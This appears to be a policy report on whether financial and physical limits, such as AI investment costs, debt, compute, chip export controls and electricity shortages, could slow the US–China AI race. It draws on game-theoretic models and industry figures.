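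The countries pay for monitoring to deter each other from cheating. It uncovers secret advances at random times, at some average monthly rate. If an advance is found in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0, the payoff from an ordinary race. At the start of the pause, each side has twelve months in which a finding is still useful. Deterring cheating therefore requires a rate of ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/12, or about 0.032 findings a month, where 3.2 is the payoff from undetected cheating and 2.5 is the payoff from keeping to the pause. This gives only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, but that is enough to make cheating not worthwhile.

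Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5 in the baseline. Monitoring that produces one finding a month would cost 27, so each country will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement needs only 0.032 findings a month, so it is possible. But if each country expects the other to cheat, both will still race.

The agreement also gets harder to keep over time. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. After two years, the window for responding if the country that is behind cheats falls from 12 months to 5.7. In the baseline case, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after month 18.9.

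### Making the race more expensive

Gan does not vary the two development costs. The results below come from changing those costs in the paper's formulas and keeping everything else at its baseline value.

If racing costs each side 1.0 instead of 0.8, the payoff is 3.0 for cheating, 0.8 for an ordinary race and still 2.5 for cooperation. The monitoring needed falls from about 0.032 to 0.021 findings a month, and the most monitoring the countries will pay for rises to 0.063. The agreement also lasts longer, past month 30. Up to this point, higher racing costs make restraint easier to sustain, as arms controllers would hope.

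Once the cost rises above 1.2, it starts to do harm. At a cost of 1.3, a country that catches its rival cheating gets 0.5 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it waits. The rival can predict this, and it still gets more from cheating (2.7) than from cooperating (2.5). The threat to restart is no longer credible, and no amount of monitoring can replace it. Each country now prefers to race if the other will pause and to pause if the other will race, so a country that can convince its rival it will keep racing regardless can get the rival to pause.

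The problem disappears when the cost is above 1.5. At 1.6, cheating yields 2.4, which is less than cooperating yields. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does, so both countries stop without a treaty or inspectors.

These results hold only if both sides face the same pressure. If one country's cost rises to 1.6 while the other's stays at 0.8, the first stops and gets 0.6, and the second races on and gets 3.2. The first has retrenched unilaterally, and the second has no reason to sign an agreement. A smaller difference has no effect at the start of the pause. If one side's cost rises to 1.0 and the other's stays at 0.8, the monitoring still has to deter the country with the cheaper programme, and that country won't pay any more for monitoring than before. The formulas also imply Huntington's condition that rising costs fall about equally on both sides, which he drew from history.

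High danger can weaken the threat to restart, just as high cost can. Gan also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

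### Paying for data centres that stand idle

A pause may not save much money, because companies that have borrowed to build data centres must repay the loans even if the chips are idle. In this game, those repayments raise the cost of pausing.

If d rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while racing still costs 0.8, cooperation yields 2.1, and each side gains only 1.1 from it. The monitoring needed to deter cheating rises to 0.058 findings a month, but the countries will pay for no more than 0.041, so the agreement fails, as it does whenever d is above about 0.44.

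In all these cases, the incentives depend on the gap between the cost of racing and the cost of pausing. If racing costs 1.2 and pausing costs 0.6, everyone is poorer than in the baseline, but the gap is still 0.6, so the incentives are the same. If most of the money is already committed, a country can therefore be under severe financial strain and have no more reason to stop than before. The United States was in a similar position in 1921, when it had already spent much of the money for its unfinished warships.

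None of these numbers is an estimate, and a cost of 1.2 does not correspond to any number of dollars. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and describes the other national values as illustrative too. The range in which higher costs do harm also depends on the inputs. It would vanish if a race by both countries carried the same 20 per cent risk as an advance by one. Cheating would then stop being worthwhile at a cost of 1.5, before the threat to restart lost its credibility at 1.8.

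Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months fits especially poorly with a pause caused by economic exhaustion, because two countries that were running out of money would be unlikely to keep building at that rate. If they built less, a country that cheated would take longer to catch up, and the agreement could last longer. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change investment but leaves this out of the model.

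### Arming, or fighting to avoid the bill

In Gan's game, the worst a rival can do is race ahead, but in the political scientist James Fearon's model, it can also attack. In *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), Fearon criticizes Richardson's model because its countries make no decisions, and the usual games about arms control because states can't use their weapons. In his own model, which he presents as a draft, two states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack.

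In the simplest version of the model, an attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms. If that multiple is 1.5, two equal states build three units each and stop. With two each, a state that secretly built one more would have a winning advantage of three to two. With three each, it would have only four to three, which is not enough to win. If attacking is easier and a multiple of 1.1 is enough, they have to build eleven units each before either is safe. In both cases the states build because it would be dangerous not to, and the race ends by itself once they are safe.

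The expense of building weapons can lead to war. If two states expect that arming to a safe level will be worse for them than an even chance of losing a war, they fight at the start. Fearon thus reaches Coe's conclusion, that peace can be too expensive to keep, through a different argument. The price of weapons has no clear effect on the risk of war, because cheaper weapons make each addition to an arsenal less expensive but also make a surprise build-up more tempting, so the states need larger arsenals to be safe.

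High upkeep costs are more clearly dangerous. A state that wins a war no longer has to maintain forces against its rival, so these costs make victory more attractive. The states must then build more to deter each other, which lengthens the race. If upkeep is expensive enough, no level of arms is safe, and the states may prefer to fight.

Fearon sees little role for treaties that stop a build-up early. A state below the safe level of arms that kept the agreement could lose a war to one that broke it, and a defeated state can't retaliate in the next round. He sees some use for a treaty when two states have more arms than they need, perhaps because their ambitions have faded, and neither dares to cut first. Better monitoring could also help, because it reduces how much a state can build before its rival notices. This is close to Gan's conclusion, although the two models treat cost very differently.

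His model fits tanks better than AI systems because it assumes that each extra weapon eventually makes less difference to who would win. A country that believes the next AI system could bring superintelligence may not accept that any level is safe.

### Racers who stop because they are rich

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about money. In its simpler model, using AI makes people richer but also adds to the risk that everyone dies. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra income, so racers eventually stop once they are rich enough.

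Currie measures the value of a year of life by how many years' consumption people would give up for it, which is about six in the United States today. Each unit of AI use adds 10 per cent to growth and 1 per cent to the risk. With these numbers, a planner acting for everyone would stop when a year of life was worth ten years' consumption, after a 55-fold rise in consumption and with a 67 per cent chance of survival. In one example, two close rivals stop much too late, when a year of life is worth about twenty years' consumption, after consumption has grown about a million-fold and with a 25 per cent chance of survival.

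In Currie's model, when the two sides start with different incomes, a poorer laggard races harder because it values extra consumption more and safety less. Pakistan and North Korea also accepted great risks and hardship to get nuclear weapons, though they mainly wanted security, which the model does not include.

Currie and Gan disagree mostly about whether a race produces wealth while it is under way. In Gan's game, development costs money, and a high enough cost makes a country stop. Currie's simpler model has no such cost, and the race itself produces the wealth that ends it. AI would look more like Gan's game if the industry were losing money, and more like Currie's model if it were enriching whole countries.

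Currie's richer model includes spending, as a share of national output. The leader can discourage the follower by investing so much in AI that matching it would hurt the follower, or by investing enough in safety that the follower can accept losing. Once discouraged, the follower spends nothing on AI, which again is unilateral retrenchment. One limit Currie lists is that the models' players face no uncertainty. In the draft, Currie also doubts that the United States could persuade China to stop racing by promising enough growth for everyone.

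Some recent models leave out development spending. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two self-interested countries may both accept a moratorium on superintelligence if the damage from losing control of it, which the paper calls its cost, is high enough. National income enters the model only as one part of the gap in capability between the two countries. A financial crisis could therefore change which country was ahead in the model, but it would not make the race harder to afford.

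In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise assume that development has no direct cost. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. They race when the risk is low. When it is high, the leader holds back until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Firms that care more about future profits are more likely to hold back. This suggests that financial strain could intensify the race, though Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss it. A firm that needs cash to survive this year has less reason to protect its profits ten years from now, so it may race harder as its money runs out.

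## What the AI race costs and who pays

Analysts expect capital expenditure by five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) to total $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, most of it on data centres and chips. The August forecast was $5.3 trillion. S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data company, published the new total on 2 December 2026, and the Chinese news site 金融界 reported the details in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流* (2026). The same companies spent $1.1 trillion in the previous five years, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

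### Spending more than comes in

In August, S&P Global still thought the AI boom lacked the weak financing of the late-1990s dot-com boom, because the companies were paying with cash from their businesses. It named a switch to debt as the main risk, and by December forecasts showed that switch happening. After the October results, analysts added $189 billion to expected capital expenditure for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 but only $102 billion to expected operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it pays for new buildings and equipment. They now expect capital expenditure to exceed operating cash flow over the three years, making free cash flow negative. They expect the five companies to have net debt of $311 billion in fiscal 2027 and $285 billion in fiscal 2028, about twice the August forecast for 2028.

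S&P Global Ratings adds SpaceX to the list and expects the six companies' capital expenditure to pass $1.3 trillion in 2027 (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). It also expects all six to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. The 2029 date depends on the assumption that revenue will grow faster in 2028 while spending growth slows.

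Epoch AI, a research group, gets a milder result by extending recent trends. The five companies' operating cash flow has been growing by about 23 per cent a year and their capital expenditure by about 70 per cent. On those trends, their combined free cash flow reaches zero around the third quarter of 2026, but Microsoft's stays positive until 2028. The companies are under cost pressure but still far from exhaustion. All five are still profitable, and increasingly so, because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over several years even though they pay for it upfront.

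Meta is under more pressure than most. On 30 October S&P changed the outlook on its credit rating from stable to negative, which means a downgrade is possible within two years. S&P forecasts that Meta's capital expenditure will rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, and says the company has fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI (IANS, *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns*, 2026). Unlike Amazon or Microsoft, Meta has no large cloud business that could rent out its spare computers. Its AA- rating is still the fourth-highest, and a one-step downgrade would leave it a very safe borrower.

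### Debt outside company balance sheets

Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings told a meeting in October that hyperscalers may carry more AI debt than outsiders can see, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). For example, a hyperscaler may in effect guarantee a data centre that another company builds, without the guarantee appearing in the hyperscaler's disclosures. Habib said S&P had no estimate of the amount but saw no need to change its ratings.

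Alphabet guarantees part of the rent that a start-up called Fluidstack pays for computers in data centres that TeraWulf builds and operates. In return, Alphabet has received a stake in TeraWulf, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), an article about technology companies acting as "shadow banks". Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has promised to cover the shortfall on several other projects if the assets lose value. A separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to the AI developer Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps to design those chips, guarantees $29 billion of that debt, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, who pieced the deal together from four other companies' filings.

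Lenders to Argentina and Chile could see what each government owed, and they acted before either defaulted. In the AI race, lenders may not know who ultimately bears the risk, so they could keep lending for too long and then stop all at once.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the spring. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute booked years ahead, and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.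 Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The net loss was far bigger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Most of it was an accounting charge, recorded because the company's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, rose in value along with the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the first version of the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

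Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, spread over roughly two decades. The total equals thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and includes about $121 billion for Google's cloud. It excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, but growth has already slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

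The hyperscalers depend on the same growth. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have $2.5 trillion of signed but undelivered orders, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for 40 per cent of them. Microsoft also owns 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have both invested in Anthropic.

### The AI build-out beside military spending

The $1.3 trillion forecast for 2027 is nearly half of the reported $2.887 trillion that the world spent on its armed forces in 2025. The table compares it with the burdens of earlier arms races. The shares are approximate, and the first assumes American output of about $33 trillion in 2027.

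| Spending | Amount in a year | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Six American hyperscalers, 2027 forecast | $1.3 trillion | About 4% |
| United States armed forces, 2025 | Just under $1 trillion | About 3% |
| British navy, early 1920s | £82 million | About 1.5% |
| Soviet armed forces, early 1980s | Disputed | 15–20% |

On these figures, six companies will soon be spending more on AI than the United States spends on its armed forces. As a share of national output, that is more than twice what Britain was spending on its navy when it agreed to scrap battleships, though Britain was also paying heavy interest on its war debt. Soviet military spending took up a far larger share of output than AI does, and even then it was years before the Soviet Union made any cuts.

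The comparison is rough because the companies build some of their data centres abroad and use some for ordinary cloud computing and advertising. It also equates two very different kinds of spending.

### How data centres differ from battleships

A battleship costs money every year until the navy scraps it, whereas a data centre can pay for itself. Each new ship therefore brings a government in a naval race closer to its spending limit, while a company moves further from its limit if its AI revenue grows faster than its costs. According to S&P Global, an investment boom usually ends when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance. Companies could reach that point and stop building regardless of what China or any other rival was doing.

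In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calculates how much revenue would be enough to justify AI investment, using a high estimate of $9 trillion over five years. A 10 per cent return would require $900 billion of profit a year, which he thinks implies about $2.7 trillion of revenue. Applying the same ratios to S&P's $5.8 trillion gives $1.7 trillion of revenue a year. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $68 billion a year, or 4 per cent of that. The comparison is a little unfair, since the hyperscalers also earn money from their new data centres in other ways, but AI companies clearly have to grow several times over.

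The AI race also differs from the naval races in who pays. Taxpayers paid for the *Hood* and the *Mutsu*, and the finance ministers who had to find the money could argue for a treaty in cabinet. Shareholders and bondholders are paying for most of the AI build-out. They can refuse to put in more money, but they cannot negotiate with China, and it would make more sense for a bondholder worried about Meta to press Meta to build less than to ask Chinese companies to do so. Private funding therefore makes unilateral cuts more likely than a treaty. The London banks of 1902 are a partial exception, because they lent to both sides and could press both. American and Chinese AI companies have no common lender with that much influence.

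Companies have also promised much of the money in advance. Britain kept most of the money for its four battlecruisers because it had spent little on them when it cancelled them. An AI company that stopped would still owe rent on its data centres, which narrows the gap between the cost of racing and the cost of pausing in a game like Gan's. Some of the contracts can be ended early, however. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but capefearadvisors points out that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. The saving from a pause would depend on clauses like this, most of which are not public.

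Finally, the government gains from the spending. It taxes the wages of the people who build and run data centres and, eventually, the companies' profits. A 2025 law delays much of the tax on profits by letting American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. But S&P estimates that roughly half of American private-sector growth over the past year came from technology and AI. A treasury secretary today would therefore expect an AI treaty to reduce growth and tax revenue, at least at first, unlike a finance minister in 1921, who could expect an arms treaty to help balance the budget.

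### Rival companies or rival states?

Most AI spending doesn't meet Huntington's definition of an arms race, because the competitors are companies, not states. If China abandoned AI tomorrow, Google would still compete with Microsoft, and OpenAI with Anthropic. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company plans to use AI to speed up its own research and says its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down much unless the whole industry does. States in a naval race face the same pressure to keep up, but the AI companies are mostly in the same country and under the same laws.

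Ferguson describes two races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. The race between the countries is real too. The White House speaks of a national strategy to achieve "global AI dominance", and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said it will be "game over" if the United States does not win. American forces used Anthropic's Claude as part of their targeting system in the war with Iran. The government also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which it would have little reason to do if the contest were purely commercial.

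The commercial race and the arms race use the same data centres, so it is hard to say how much of the $5.8 trillion belongs to each. The best evidence is probably that company boards decide the amounts, based on their customers and competitors, while the government has mostly removed obstacles. The spending is therefore mainly commercial competition, and the arms race consists of the export controls and the armed forces' use of the models. If cost forced the companies to slow down, Washington might start funding them rather than negotiate.

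Ferguson argues that a détente between the governments would also reduce the pressure on the companies. This seems only partly right, because fear of China gives companies a good argument against regulation but isn't why they compete for customers.

### China's bill

Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts the combined capital expenditure of five American companies and four Chinese ones (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) at $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, and later said it would spend more. Late in 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was planning to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion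 that year.

The Chinese government pays for more of the race than the American government does, above all in chipmaking. In May 2024 it set up the third and largest of its national semiconductor funds, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), only a quarter of one per cent of China's annual output. Total state support is higher, because local governments and state banks add subsidies and cheap loans that no outsider has counted reliably. Comparisons between the two countries therefore have some of the same problems as the CIA's estimates of the Soviet defence burden.

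China's public finances are under strain for reasons unrelated to AI. A long housing slump has cut what local governments earn from selling land, and in November 2024 Beijing announced a 10-trillion-yuan programme to refinance their hidden debts. Its official deficit target for 2025, about 4 per cent of GDP, was the highest in decades. But AI is too small a part of the budget for this strain to force a choice between AI and other spending. Beijing could double the semiconductor fund with little effect on the budget. A sudden refusal by lenders is a real danger for American AI companies, but it is much less likely to stop Chinese ones because Beijing controls the largest banks.

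Chip controls make each unit of compute more expensive for China but probably reduce its total spending. Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, that print the finest circuits. As a result, Ferguson writes, China cannot make advanced chips at scale and at a reasonable cost. But Chinese companies also can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. This constraint looks more like the Royal Navy's timber shortage than a shortage of money, and Chinese companies are trying to get around it with their own chips.

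Ferguson's "eleven-fold advantage" in computing power for the United States comes from a policy paper in which Anthropic argued that America would have about eleven times China's compute if it tightened its export controls. The number is a forecast by a company that wants those tighter controls, not a measurement of the present gap.

Developers who follow also spend less than those who lead. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the models themselves, and American companies accuse them of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic expected others, including foreign developers, to match its Mythos model within six to eighteen months. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and the purchase of the chips, so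 it understates the full cost, which was surely still far below American budgets.

Cheap models may also hurt the leaders financially. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter, and Nolan suggests competitors' lower prices may be one reason. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, thinks competition from open models, which anyone can download and run, is slowly reducing AI companies' profits. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Schelling's five-cent bullet is a reasonable comparison, although Chinese companies have commercial reasons for giving models away and may not intend to hurt the leaders.

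The AI race is not exhausting the United States and China at the same rate. American investors are spending much more and could withdraw suddenly, while China is behind and can sustain its lower spending. By Huntington's reasoning, China therefore has little reason to pause in return for an American pause.

### How much progress depends on money

The final training of a leading model costs much less than the totals suggest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent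 in the third quarter. These prices are illustrative, but even if they are several times too low, the training run remains a small part of the budget.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $100 million in compute today will cost about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two. Models would therefore keep improving for some time even if every company froze its spending. A company one year behind the leader could also do the same work for a sixth of the price if it had learned the leader's methods.

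Developing those methods also takes a great deal of compute, however, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR, an evaluation group that studied Anthropic's research at first hand, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check these estimates.

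Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives too little credit to compute. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and once Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share falls below half. He uses a simple formula in which

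software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With labour unchanged, halving research compute slows research by roughly a quarter (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). If compute fell by 90 per cent, research would run at about 35 per cent of its former speed. If the United States really had eleven times China's research compute and equally good researchers, its software would improve about three times as fast. These results depend on the exponents, which are guesses, and on the assumption that labour can partly replace compute. Still, they suggest that a shortage of money would slow AI research substantially without stopping it.

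This makes AI harder to limit through money than battleships were, since a navy that stopped paying its shipyards got no new ships. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Such a limit would apply to a model's ability rather than its cost, so it would still hold after training became cheaper. Kaplan sees merit in the idea but warns that the measure misses the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

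### Are the only constraints financial and physical?

In the abstract of his June 2026 paper, Ferguson claims that neither AI race is meaningfully regulated, "so that the only constraints are financial and physical". If he were right, a shortage of money or electricity would be the most likely thing to stop the races, and economic exhaustion would matter a great deal as a route to restraint.

His own list of nine constraints is broader. Four are plainly physical: the computing power available for running models, the number of advanced chip factories, the number of lithography machines and the supply of electricity. One is financial, the capacity of capital markets to provide up to $9 trillion in five years. Two are technical, since models may lose the ability to keep learning and training data may run short. Another is a shortage of skilled people, and the last is political, a public backlash.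 He reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

Some of the physical constraints are also political. ASML could sell machines to willing Chinese buyers, but governments forbid it. For China, the tightest limit on the race is therefore a foreign policy that Washington could quickly tighten or relax. Ferguson discusses these export controls at length, but his abstract leaves them out. His claim better describes American companies in June 2026, when the president had just signed an order that only asked some developers to submit powerful models for voluntary review.

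Money was also fairly easy to raise by the autumn. The six hyperscalers had raised more than $400 billion in debt and shares by the end of August, and Li Chang, an S&P analyst, said investors were absorbing the new bonds without much trouble. Weaker borrowers had a harder time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, faced rising borrowing costs. Zandi warned that AI could be the first part of the economy to struggle if interest rates stayed as high as they were for more than a quarter or two.

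Ferguson's argument from exhaustion is about the state's finances. The United States has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and by 2036 the interest bill may be twice as large. He concludes that it cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race with anyone. This argument is reasonable for missiles and warships, but much weaker for AI as long as private investors pay for the data centres. Tax from a successful AI industry would also help pay the interest.

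His main argument for an agreement is that both countries have something to fear. He thinks China should want one now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American cyberattack, and that the United States should offer one before China decides to strike first or take control of Taiwan's chip industry. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union refused serious talks until it had caught up in nuclear weapons, but he expects China's weakness to make it more willing to negotiate. Perhaps it will, though Germany did not accept a naval limit before 1914 even though it was behind at sea.

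## Electricity shortages and opposition to data centres

Electricity is one of the physical limits on Ferguson's list. In the United States, a shortage already affects where companies can build data centres and is delaying some of them, but China has far more power to spare. So far, American companies and officials have responded by looking for more electricity rather than seeking an agreement.

### What a data centre has to wait for

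The biggest AI sites now under construction will each need at least one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), of power. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and would supply about 800,000 American homes.

A company can build a data centre and fill it with servers in about two years, but getting power to it often takes longer. Someone has to build generators, the grid company has to study the connection and perhaps add new lines, and officials have to grant permits. Turbines and transformers are also scarce. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, had sold nearly everything it could produce until 2028. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer in 2025 at about two and a half years. New power stations also wait to connect to the grid. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory,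 the typical plant finished in 2023 had applied for a connection almost five years earlier. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in.

In Texas, requests for power have far outrun supply. ERCOT runs most of the state's grid, and its *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 large users had requested more than 438 GW, with nearly 90 per cent of the requests coming from data centres. That was five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. Much of this demand will never exist, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. Many applications are also poor, and ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) reports that only about 18 per cent of the 290 technical models it reviewed were acceptable the first time. Even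 so, the real projects may need more power than Texas can supply. Wilden's *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (2026) reports that Ascend Analytics, an energy consultancy, expects more than 80 per cent of the new large users seeking a connection to have no matching generation by 2030.

PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in thirteen states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in a future year. In the July auction for 2028–29, it bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires, and only 525 MW of what it bought came from new or upgraded plants (PJM, 2026). PJM still has a reserve of 14.7 per cent, so the shortfall does not mean there will be blackouts. But in the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM would run short of power on more than 13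 days a year, over a hundred times its planning limit (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

Data centres are hard to supply with electricity because they cluster in a few regions and their developers want power within a year or two. The United States as a whole is not running out. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, expects American consumption to grow by 2.2 per cent in 2026 and 1.6 per cent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The EIA estimates that data-centre servers used about 7 per cent of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025, which is two or three per cent of all American use, excluding cooling. NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, identified no high-risk regions for the summer of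 2026, though analysts told Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, that this was only a reprieve.

### Who pays for scarce power

PJM's price for keeping one megawatt of capacity available for a day rose from $28.92 for 2024–25 to $269.92 for the following year and $325 for 2028–29, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The last figure is a legal ceiling, and PJM officials said in New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* that the price would have been $554.72 without it.

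Joseph Bowring, who heads the independent monitor of PJM's market, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to data centres, and 46 per cent of the total over four auctions (Utility Dive, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure, blame PJM instead. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), they estimate that errors in PJM's model cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations could be right, because a badly designed auction can make prices rise more than necessary when demand grows. Weather also affects prices. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the average American wholesale price will rise by 11 per cent in 2026, to $52 per megawatt-hour, mainly because of storms and a hot summer. It forecasts a 41 per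 cent rise in the PJM region.

These prices are painful for households but hardly matter to AI companies. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year would owe about $119 million for capacity at $325 per megawatt-day, plus $456 million for electricity at $52 per megawatt-hour. If the site costs roughly $40 billion to build and equip, and the owner spreads that over five years, power costs about $575 million a year and everything else costs $8 billion. Doubling the price of power would raise the total by only about 7 per cent, so a company that can get a connection will pay the higher price. The cost pressure on these companies comes from delay, which leaves expensive chips idle and customers waiting.

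Households have no such income to offset their bills. On 4 March Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from the increases. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, and he wants separate auctions for data centres that don't bring their own generation.

### Ballots and moratoria

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to the CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres.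 Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

The direct effect on supply is probably small, because these are mostly small towns, some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory, and a developer can try another county. But finding sites will take longer, and lenders may charge more. In July the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS had already warned that growing opposition could weaken the credit of data-centre projects. Other counties may also be less willing to accept data centres than they used to be. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

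State governments can do more. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause of up to a year on new data centres that need more than 50 MW. It is the first statewide moratorium (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved one earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. At the time of Hochul's order, projects seeking more than 12 GW were waiting for connections in New York (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The state acted well before any shortage. In November its grid operator forecast a gap of 225 MW in 2033, growing to 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*, 2026).

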